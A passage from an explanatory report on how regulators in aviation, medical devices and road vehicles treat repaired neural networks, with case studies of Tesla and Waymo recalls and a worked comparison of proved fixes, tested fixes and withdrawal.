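This difference could matter for a repair. Someone judging the process will ask how the new weights were produced, and a linear program that sets them directly doesn't look like an ordinary training run. For someone judging the finished model, a proof about its final weights establishes part of what the model does, whatever method produced them. For example, a region proof can give a firm upper limit on sensitivity.

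Luettig and colleagues describe another approach, the Overarching Properties, which a working group developed with NASA and the FAA. It requires that the defined behavior be what people want, that the system implement it correctly, and that anything else in the system do no unacceptable harm. A guaranteed fix provides strong evidence that the system correctly implements the behavior in the fix's specification, but it doesn't show that the specification was right or that the side effects are acceptable.

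The FAA and EASA are trying to avoid separate approvals for the same system. The FAA belonged to the group that helped EASA develop NPA 2025-07, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, June 2026) reported that the two agencies' leaders would regularly review progress on certification and flight-deck automation. Until the agencies agree on a standard, a developer who sells in both markets may have to justify the same fix twice.

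### Letting a simple monitor overrule the network

Runtime assurance reduces how much depends on the network. A simple program monitors the aircraft and switches control to a simple backup when the network is about to endanger the aircraft. Developers can take the monitor and backup through the usual DO-178C process. ASTM International, another standards organization, describes this design in its standard F3269.

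Suppose a network flies a drone that must stay above a certain height. The drone never descends faster than 5 meters per second, and the backup can slow a descent by 2.5 meters per second every second. Stopping from full speed then takes 5² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 5 meters. If the monitor and controls need up to 0.2 seconds to react, the drone can drop another meter. The monitor must take over no later than 6 meters above the limit, or 8 meters if the altimeter can be wrong by 2 meters.

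This calculation doesn't use the network's weights. A developer can therefore retrain or repair the network, and the argument that the drone stays above the height limit still holds as long as the drone, its sensors and the backup stay the same. A bad fix makes the backup take over more often, so the drone is less useful but still stays above the limit.

The design has several limits:

- The monitor protects only against the dangers that its developers thought of. Keeping the drone above a certain height doesn't stop it from flying into restricted airspace.
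- It has to recognize danger without the network's help. A simple program can check a height, but it can't check whether a camera image shows a runway, and a program that could do so reliably might make the network unnecessary.
- A safe alternative must exist. A drone can climb or hover, but an aircraft just above the runway may have no action that is always safe.
- The monitor and the network may fail together if they share a sensor or a computer. A large patch that slows the network could also delay the monitor if both run on the same processor, so the developer has to reserve time for the monitor.
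- A monitor with wide safety margins is easier to verify but interrupts the network more often, even when nothing is wrong.

For perception, developers can at least look for inputs unlike those in the training data. Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* considers such monitoring for a network that detects other aircraft. Luettig and colleagues describe a lamp-identifying system in which a second network rejects unfamiliar electrical readings before the main one classifies them. But the second network can miss an unfamiliar reading or reject a familiar one, and it isn't a simple, fully verified monitor. For emergency lighting, Luettig and colleagues therefore also require a design in which no single failure disables the whole system.

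Adding a monitor doesn't automatically reduce the evidence a developer must provide for the network itself. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA won't lower a network's assurance level simply because it is part of a larger system. A developer who wants credit for a monitor should agree on that with the regulator before building it.

### Whether any rule requires a proved fix

Neither DO-178C nor EASA's concept paper requires a developer to prove that a repaired network is correct. DO-333 applies only if the developer chooses to use formal methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives. The FAA decides for each project what evidence it will accept.

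Both authorities can accept a proof as one kind of evidence, and ForMuLA suggests that it would help most with stability, robustness and precisely written behavior. But a proof doesn't currently make approval possible at levels A and B under EASA's guidance or the draft of ED-324. It also doesn't replace the evidence about data, performance on new inputs and the aircraft's own hardware. A developer can therefore seek approval for a best-effort fix using tests and records. Even a fix with a flawless proof can be refused approval if the network has become less accurate elsewhere.

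## How medical-device and road-vehicle regulators treat a changed model

Aviation authorities want evidence about a changed network before it is used in flight. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve a procedure for changing a model long before anyone makes the change. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road vehicles in the US, approves neither the procedure nor the change. Car companies release their own fixes, and NHTSA investigates if a fault seems to persist.

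### Approving a change before anyone makes it

A company that sells a medical device in the United States generally needs a new FDA authorization before changing the device significantly. This rule suits a hip implant better than a model that its maker could retrain every month. With a predetermined change control plan, the company describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The company can then release any change that follows the plan without applying again.

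McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that predetermined change control plans are available on all three main routes to market: 510(k) clearance, for devices similar to one already on sale; de novo authorization, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk; and premarket approval, for the riskiest devices. The FDA first published final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

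A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists as the planned changes, the method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact:

1. The description of modifications names each change, such as "retrain the model on images from additional scanners". It has to be specific enough for the FDA to judge, and the device normally has to keep its intended use.
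2. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the pass marks, which the company therefore chooses before it has any results.
3. The impact assessment compares the changed device with the original. It covers the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the tests keep those risks under control.

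If the new model misses a pass mark, the company can't release it under the plan. The company has to apply again to make a significant change that the plan doesn't describe.

### What counts as enough evidence

The pass marks are usually statistical. Suppose a company sells software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans, and its plan allows retraining on scans from more hospitals. The protocol requires a fresh set of test scans, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity (the share of real bleeds that the software flags) must be at least 88%.

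The test set contains 400 scans with bleeding. The old model flags 360 of them (90%), and the retrained model flags 368 (92%). The interval for the retrained model runs from about 89.3% to 94.7%, so the model passes. If the company had tested only 100 such scans and the model had flagged 92, the interval would have started at 86.7% and the model would have failed. The protocol also needs a limit on false alarms, because a model that flags every scan has perfect sensitivity.

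The model that passed still misses 32 of the 400 bleeds. Those 32 could include 20 that the old model found, if the new model finds 28 that the old one missed. A company that wants to prevent such a swap can add a limit on the negative flip rate to its protocol. It should also limit how often it tests new candidates on the same scans.

Caption Guidance, an early device with such a plan, is software that tells someone taking an ultrasound of the heart how to move the probe. The FDA authorized it in February 2020 and a year later highlighted the maker's use of a change control plan. In one of the studies behind the original authorization, eight nurses without ultrasound experience used the software to scan 240 patients, and cardiologists judged the images. The images were good enough to assess the size of the left ventricle in 237 patients, but the right ventricle in only 222.

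With 237 successes in 240, the true success rate is plausibly between about 96% and nearly 100%, provided later patients and users resemble those in the study. That evidence was enough for a device whose images a doctor then examines. An update to such a device would need the same kind of evidence, but not proof that the guidance works for every possible heart.

A company could still include a proof among its acceptance criteria. For the bleeding detector, it could require a verifier to prove that small changes in brightness never alter the model's answer on any of 500 listed scans. The protocol would also need tests of the model's accuracy on new patients.

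### Whether a plan covers an unexpected fault

Ropes & Gray (2024) consider the plans particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. The plans help less with unexpected faults. If the bleeding detector turns out to miss bleeds near metal implants, retraining it on more scans with implants may fit the plan, but adding a second network that recognizes metal probably doesn't.

The method of repair matters too. If the protocol describes retraining by gradient descent, a linear program that sets the last layer's weights directly is a different procedure, even if the resulting network would pass every test. A company that may later use a guaranteed method should therefore describe it in the plan.

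A company with a plan still has its other duties. For example, it generally has to report a fix to the FDA within ten working days if the fix reduces a health risk posed by devices already in use.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, which include hiring software and many medical devices. The provider of such a system must assess it before release and show that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight.

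A later change is a "substantial modification" if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the provider didn't plan it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the requirements. A system changed in this way needs a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the original assessment.

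The FDA reviews every plan itself, while the AI Act lets providers of most stand-alone systems, including hiring software, do their own assessments. Medical devices that need an outside assessor under existing EU law also need one under the Act.

The Act sets no figure for how much a system's accuracy must change to affect compliance. A provider that makes an unplanned repair to a network will have to argue that the system still meets the requirements. Counts of correct answers gained and lost would be useful evidence, but a proof that outputs stay the same outside the repaired region would be stronger.

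A provider that has reason to think its system doesn't comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the companies that distribute and use it. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and tell the authorities. These duties can conflict with the rule on modifications, because an urgent correction may be substantial and need a new assessment. The provider can then disable the system while it prepares that assessment.

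None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on July 27, 2026, as Cooley reports, and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Obligations apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in hiring, education or border control | December 2, 2027 |
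| Systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates | August 2, 2028 |

A system already on the market when these obligations take effect for its type is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so a large enough repair could bring an old system under the Act. The Act mostly leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval rules.

### What a US recall requires

Car manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA doesn't approve a driving system before it goes on sale. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it to NHTSA and remedy it at no cost to the owner. This counts as a recall even if the remedy is an over-the-air software update.

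The manufacturer has to describe the remedy but doesn't have to show in advance that it works. In 2026, the driverless-taxi company Waymo recalled its vehicles because they might drive into standing water on faster roads. Waymo was still developing a remedy, so NHTSA told it to file a description later. As an interim measure, Waymo had tightened the weather limits and updated the maps for all affected vehicles by April 20.

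After a recall, the manufacturer reports every quarter how many vehicles have received the remedy. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 vehicles in its Autopilot recall, or 98.8%. This figure counts installations and doesn't measure whether the update worked.

NHTSA can check whether a remedy works by studying crash reports, testing vehicles and demanding data from the manufacturer. If it has doubts, it can open a recall query, a formal investigation into whether the remedy is adequate.

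### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it at all times. An NHTSA investigation identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering every model it had produced with Autopilot.

The declared defect wasn't in how the network saw the road. Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse, and changed those controls instead. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy:

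| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers confuse Autopilot's modes | Optional one-pull activation, after which an accidental steering override turns off both steering and speed control |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention right after switching it on | More monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers keep ignoring warnings | One-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns |
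| Alerts are too small | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

On April 25, 2024, less than five months after the filing, NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened a recall query. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In nine, the car hit something or someone in its path. In six, the car lost grip, and in five, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering while the speed control stayed on. The original investigation had identified the same three types of crash.

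NHTSA also tested the remedy. Its testers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update if the driver-facing camera was covered. One-pull activation was off by default in cars already on the road that received the update, but the testers could change the setting while driving. A fix that drivers can reverse may work in a test but be turned off in many of the cars in use.

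Twenty crashes show that the remedy didn't prevent every crash of these kinds, but they don't show whether it helped. Suppose there had been ten such crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot before the update. If the updated cars had driven 400 million miles on Autopilot, an unchanged rate would have produced 40 crashes, so 20 would mean the rate had halved. If they had driven only 100 million, the rate would have doubled.

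NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot in use, separately for cars with and without the remedy. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent, and how it had calculated the figure. Even with this data, the comparison would be imperfect, because owners who install updates quickly may drive differently from those who wait, and once nearly every car has the update, few cars without it remain for comparison.

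Tesla had meanwhile released other updates that seemed to address problems raised in the same investigation, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads. NHTSA asked why they weren't part of the recall. Such updates also make it harder to judge whether the recall remedy worked, because any of them could have caused a later fall in crashes.

NHTSA does not appear to have closed the query. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) describes a different investigation, which NHTSA closed in April 2026 despite reports of about 100 crashes. The investigation covered nearly 2.6 million vehicles and concerned a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone. The crashes were mostly minor, low-speed collisions, and nobody was hurt.

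### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove past it.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the fault to a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The feature had not caused this problem before the update changed the predictions it received.

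On September 22, Waymo's monitoring picked up an event that the company later recognized as the first of its kind. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after a Waymo car in Georgia drove around a stopped bus near children getting off. By then, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. Its engineers found the cause in October, and on October 30 the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule. It updated the cars in stages between November 5 and 17.

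The fix stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo told NHTSA that it had validated the update, but its report gives no test results. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, the last from November 14, and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 school-bus violations by Waymo vehicles. According to The Robot Report, five of them came after Waymo had said that updates would solve the problem. The district asked the company to stop driving at times when children get on and off buses. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo agreed to a recall but not to the suspension, because it believed its recent fixes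 were sufficient.

Waymo filed the recall on December 10, 2025. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received the update more than three weeks earlier.

On January 12, 2026, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

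This seems to be a different fault from the one in the recall, though the result for the children at the bus stop was the same. A proof that the network always recognizes a stopped school bus wouldn't have covered this fault, because the car acted on a person's wrong answer.

NHTSA opened a recall query on November 6, 2026, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was in every car. NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

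The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the period after the fix may have been much longer. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 15 in the next 25 school weeks. 60% of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly number fell from 1.1 to 0.6. But Waymo had promised more than a modest reduction. If the fault in the recall was the main cause and the fix removed it, incidents should have become rare.

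Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and the first months of a new school year. A violation also leads to a citation only if a camera records it or a police officer sees it. A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars passed illegally. Total mileage is not very informative because most miles involve no school bus.

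Waymo has had to return to another fault too. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on June 16, 2026, and resumed freeway service from June 25. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes and others failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The closed-lane fault in November may have a different cause from the one in June, but that makes little difference to a passenger in a closed lane.

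### UN update rules and voluntary standards

In the European Union, Japan and other places that apply UN Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer needs a certified system for managing software updates. Before each update, it must assess and record whether the update affects any part of the vehicle that the authorities approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need a new or extended approval before releasing it. The manufacturer must also protect updates from tampering, tell owners about them, and make sure a failed installation leaves the car with its previous software or in a safe state. The United States doesn't apply this regulation.

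These rules make it possible to tell which software a car is running and who checked it, but they don't set a minimum accuracy for a retrained network.

Two voluntary documents deal more directly with the model. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it have to write safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data, collect evidence that the component meets the requirements, and keep monitoring it in use. After retraining a model, they have to work out which of the old evidence still holds.

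UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. When the product changes, the company must review every part of the argument that the change affects. It must also choose measurements that would reveal a false claim. To check the claim that its cars stay stopped for school buses, for example, the company could count how many buses the cars pass illegally per 1,000 encountered. Neither document requires a proof or sets a general pass mark.

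### Approving the procedure or judging the result

Under the FDA's approach, Waymo would have needed a plan for its August 2025 release that covered changes to its predictions, with pass marks set in advance. The tests might have caught the fault, but only if they included cars waiting beside school buses. The test writers would have had to suspect that better predictions could interfere with a feature for letting buses through.

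Preapproval also relies on tests, which can miss rare failures and may no longer apply once patients, scanners or roads change. The tests may leave out part of the system too. If Waymo had tested only its software, for example, it could not have found the remote worker's mistake.

NHTSA's approach covers the whole system in real use, including failures that nobody thought to test for. But the public is exposed to a bad fix until someone notices. NHTSA opened the recall query nearly a year after Waymo completed its update. NHTSA may also struggle to separate the effect of a fix from that of other updates, as in the Tesla case.

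Judging a fix by its results works only when failures are visible. School buses carry cameras, so a car that passes one illegally is easy to spot. When a brain-scan model misses a small bleed, the patient may get worse days later, and nobody may connect that with the software. For such a device, a test on scans with known answers can reveal more than years of complaints. Crash and citation counts also don't capture excessive caution, such as a repaired car that keeps stopping for no reason.

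Once its obligations apply, the AI Act will combine the two approaches by requiring providers of high-risk systems to assess a system before release and collect performance data afterward. A company elsewhere can do the same voluntarily. For a school-bus fix, it could set the highest acceptable rate of illegal passes before release, then count how many school buses its cars meet and how many they pass illegally.

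## Choosing between a proved fix, a tested fix and withdrawal

Aviation, medical-device and road-vehicle regulators rarely require a proved fix, so operators usually have to decide for themselves whether a proof is worth having. They can also withdraw the system, which stops the fault at once but loses all the system's benefits. Researchers disagree about how much a proof should count in this choice.

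### One fault and three choices

Suppose a warehouse uses an image classifier to sort returned goods. An ordinary error puts an item on the wrong shelf. A fault also makes the classifier send about 500 damaged batteries a year back to the shelves as good stock, where they could catch fire. Let w be the harm of one missed battery, measured in ordinary errors. If w is 10, missing one battery is as bad as misplacing ten items.

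The warehouse has three choices:

- A proved fix covers the kinds of picture that engineers could describe in a specification. It removes 100 of the 500 missed batteries and causes no new errors.
- A tested fix, made by retraining, removes 400 but misplaces 600 more items.
- Withdrawal means that workers sort by hand. They catch every damaged battery, but the extra work costs as much as 2,000 misplaced items.

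| Choice | Missed batteries per year | Added cost in ordinary errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 500 | 0 | 500w |
| Proved fix | 400 | 0 | 400w |
| Tested fix | 100 | 600 | 100w + 600 |
| Withdrawal | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The proved fix does the least harm when w is below 2, the tested fix when w is between 2 and 14, and withdrawal when w is above 14. The proved fix is best here only when the fault is mild, because the system would still miss most of the batteries it misses now. People usually want proofs for the most dangerous faults, where this one would not be the best choice.

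The thresholds depend heavily on how well the tested fix works. If it removes only 250 missed batteries, its total harm is 250w + 600. The proved fix is then best when w is below 4, the tested fix when w is between 4 and 5.6, and withdrawal when w is above 5.6. If the tested fix removes 220 or fewer, it is not the best choice at any value of w.

They also depend on what the new errors are. If 300 of the tested fix's 600 new errors were missed batteries of another kind, its total harm would be 400w + 300, which is always higher than the proved fix's. The example also favors the proved fix, because many guaranteed fixes in experiments broke correct answers outside their specification.

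### Whether high-stakes systems should carry proofs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that above some level of risk, developers should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee, and that tests alone can't supply one. Testers can miss a serious failure, and an attacker may be better at finding it. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

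Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Network repair normally has no world model. Engineers can prove that the classifier outputs "damaged battery" for certain pictures, but whether the battery ends up in a fireproof bin also depends on the conveyor belt and the staff.

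Dalrymple and colleagues show how to account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 10,000 steps, this lower bound is 99% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in 10,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues want a limit on the harm from the whole system, which a regulator could misread as a rule to prefer whichever fix has a proof. In the warehouse, if w is 10, following that rule would mean choosing the proved fix, with a total harm of 4,000, over the tested fix, with 1,600. Neither fix would meet a limit of 50 missed batteries a year, so the warehouse would have to withdraw the classifier or find a better fix. That is the right result if w is 20, but if w is 5, the limit forces the warehouse to accept a harm of 2,000 when the tested fix would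 have caused 1,100.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, one of the paper's authors, proposes a law banning artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) without quantitative safety bounds, just as the law bans selling drugs without them. But drug companies get their figures from clinical trials, so the comparison supports requiring quantitative bounds more than requiring a proof.

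### How much of the world a proof can cover

Critics reply that a proof applies to a mathematical description, and that nobody can describe the most worrying situations accurately enough. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a system that checks whether a DNA sequence is safe to manufacture. A proof would need a model of what the sequence could do in a human body. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that building one would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists still don't know the function of about 40% of human RNA. The talk is in favor of verified software but argues that it can't replace work on the safety of AI itself.

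A sound proof helps only if it describes the system that is running. A customer who uses a model over the internet has no simple way to check that.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can include uncertainty. For example, if nobody can predict what a person will do, the proof can cover every action in a wide range. Engineers can also make the proof easier by replacing a network, or part of one, with an ordinary program they can verify.

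The two sides disagree mostly about proofs of what happens in the world. The proof behind a fix usually covers something narrower, a network's outputs. The critics' argument is a reason to check how much of the fault the proof covers (a fifth, in the warehouse case), but not to reject the fix. The argument also doesn't show that tests are more reliable, because a change in the inputs can undermine a test result as well as a proof.

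### Arguing from several kinds of evidence

A third group would make the proof one part of a safety case, the kind of structured argument that the UL 4600 standard calls for. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one kind of evidence and expert judgment as another. One of its criteria for a good proof is whether the verified model matches the system as built. Dalrymple and colleagues are closer to this view than their title suggests, since they call for a safety case based on tests, theory or both. They also want engineers to monitor the system in use and keep a backup ready.

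The warehouse could combine its two fixes. Suppose the retrained classifier still misses 100 batteries a year, 20 of them in pictures the specification covers. Engineers could then repair the retrained classifier and prove that it handles those pictures. If the repair broke nothing else, the total harm would be 80w + 600, and withdrawal would be the best choice only if w were above 17.5, instead of 14. The safety case would use the proof for the specified pictures, a new test for the others, and regular checks of batteries on the shelves to confirm both.

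Combining evidence has a risk, because a strong proof of one claim can make a reader less critical of the others. The proof about the specified pictures doesn't make the estimate for the remaining 80 batteries more reliable. Someone also has to decide how many missed batteries are acceptable, because a safety case doesn't settle that.

### What decides the choice

An operator can get a useful proof only if someone can specify the fault. Nobody can define "damaged battery" in terms of pixels, so the proved fix covers only some of the pictures. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a requirement is sometimes easier to write for a whole system than for one component. For example, engineers can specify that a car must not hit anything, even if they can't specify what counts as correctly recognizing an object.

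The warehouse could add a rule that sends every return with a battery's barcode to a worker. Suppose this catches 450 of the 500 damaged batteries and does as much harm as 100 misplaced items. The total harm is 50w + 100, which is lower than the tested fix's for any w and lower than full withdrawal's when w is below 38. The rule is a partial withdrawal, and engineers can check it completely because it is a few lines of ordinary code. An operator should look for such an option before comparing ways to change the network.

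The calculation changes when people try to fool the classifier. Suppose customers get a full refund if a damaged battery passes as good, and they tell each other which packaging fools the classifier. After a fix that removes 400 of the 500 errors, they may switch to packaging that still works. In the worst case, the warehouse still misses 500 damaged batteries a year, and the tested fix, with a total harm of 500w + 600, is worse than no fix. A proved fix fails in the same way unless its specification covers every picture that customers can produce.

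Severity matters most near a threshold. If the tested fix removes 400 errors, a manager who thinks w is 5 and one who thinks it is 12 both choose it. If it removes 250, the second manager would choose withdrawal, so they have to settle their disagreement about w. The total harm also doesn't show who suffers it. The company pays for misplaced items, but a fire would endanger the workers, who may not accept that trade.

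Withdrawing a system while a fix is being prepared can be worthwhile even when permanent withdrawal isn't. Suppose w is 10 and the retrained classifier needs three months of testing. Running the faulty classifier for those months causes harm of 1,250, while sorting by hand costs 500, so the warehouse should sort by hand until the fix is ready. In this example, temporary withdrawal makes sense whenever w is above 4, but permanent withdrawal is best only when w is above 14. Some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't simply stop, so they need a backup that can take over safely.

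An operator who can reverse a fix can take more risk with it. Suppose w is 10 and the tested fix is equally likely to remove 400 errors or 250. Over a year, the average harm from the fix is (1,600 + 3,100) ÷ 2 = 2,350, so withdrawal looks better, with a harm of 2,000. But the warehouse could try the fix for a month and go back to sorting by hand if it removes only 250 errors. The harm over the year is then 1,600 in the good case and about 2,090 in the bad one, for an average of about 1,850, which is less than the harm from withdrawal.

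The trial works only if the warehouse can tell the two cases apart. In a month, the classifier would miss about 8 batteries in the good case and 21 in the bad one. If workers recheck the batteries on the shelves, that difference is usually clear enough. A trial is much harder to justify if one missed battery could burn down the building. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement, in which a system runs for a fixed period and then shuts down or enters a safe mode unless someone has verified it again.

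### Whether cheaper proofs change the choice

Even a free proof doesn't help the warehouse if it still covers only 100 of the 500 errors, because the thresholds stay at 2 and 14. But if lower costs let engineers specify and prove enough for the proved fix to remove 300 errors, that fix is the best choice for w up to 6.

AI has greatly reduced the work needed to prove properties of ordinary software. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, note that an older proof, of the roughly 8,700-line operating system core seL4, took years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry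 Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux.

Google DeepMind went beyond crashes and used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer checked. To rely on the result, people still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. According to a news report that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, the project took four weeks.

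Proved fixes are harder for networks than for ordinary programs. Nearly every program should avoid crashing, so engineers can use that requirement for all 123 libraries without defining the right output for each. A classifier that misses a damaged battery doesn't crash, so a no-crash proof would hold before and after the fix. Programmers also write each part of a program for a purpose, so a proof can cover one part at a time, and programmers can often fix a bug it exposes by changing a few lines. Engineers can't do either with a network's weights.

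Some researchers want to get around this by turning networks into programs. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes software that analyzed a network trained to add numbers, wrote equivalent Python code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition has a short, exact method, but nobody knows of one for recognizing damaged batteries.

Making software proofs easier to produce can still help with a network fix, because ordinary code surrounds the network. Engineers could prove that the verifier is sound, that the program running the network works correctly, and that a runtime monitor takes over when it should. Safer backups and barcode rules could then make partial withdrawal more attractive.

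Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the hard part. They describe a test in which an AI tool had to translate into formal language the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The tool made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never true and the false statement can be proved. A network specification can fail in the same way if it covers only pictures that no camera could produce.

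Experts make such mistakes too. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), a critical review of the verification company Cryspen, describes an encryption library whose specification computed a different function from the official standard. The checker skipped the proof comparing the code with this specification, so verification did not catch the mismatch. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that large verified components have remained free of bugs over the past decade, while bugs repeatedly appeared in the unverified code around them. Developers and users often found those bugs by testing and reading the code.

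### What a regulator should ask

Dalrymple and colleagues want regulators to be able to challenge a developer's assumptions. For either kind of fix, a regulator could ask the applicant:

1. How many of the known failures does the fix remove, and what will happen when the others occur?
2. Which new errors does it cause, and how serious is the worst of them?
3. How harmful did you assume the fault to be, and at what level of harm would you choose differently?
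4. Why not withdraw the system, or at least stop using it for the affected inputs? What protects people until the fix is ready?
5. Who could gain by triggering the fault, and how much control do they have over the inputs?
6. What result in service would make you reverse the fix, who is watching for it, and how quickly can you act?

An applicant with a proved fix should also answer these questions:

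1. What does the proof establish, in plain words, and which real failures fall within its specification?
2. Does the verifier reject the old network? In the Signal project, the researchers ran their tool on older versions with known flaws, and it correctly failed to verify them. If a verifier approves a network that has the fault, the specification doesn't describe the fault.
3. Could a useless network pass, such as one that labels every item a damaged battery?
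4. What does the proof assume about the hardware and the inputs, and how do you check those assumptions in service?
5. How do you know that the network in service is exactly the one in the proof?

For a tested fix, the regulator needs answers to a different set:

1. Did anyone use the test cases to make the fix or to choose it, and how many other fixes did you try?
2. What failure rate does the test rule out, with what confidence, and is that low enough for this fault?
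3. Which conditions of use did the test leave out, and which changes would require a new test?
4. Could you have specified and proved any part of the fix, and if so, why didn't you?
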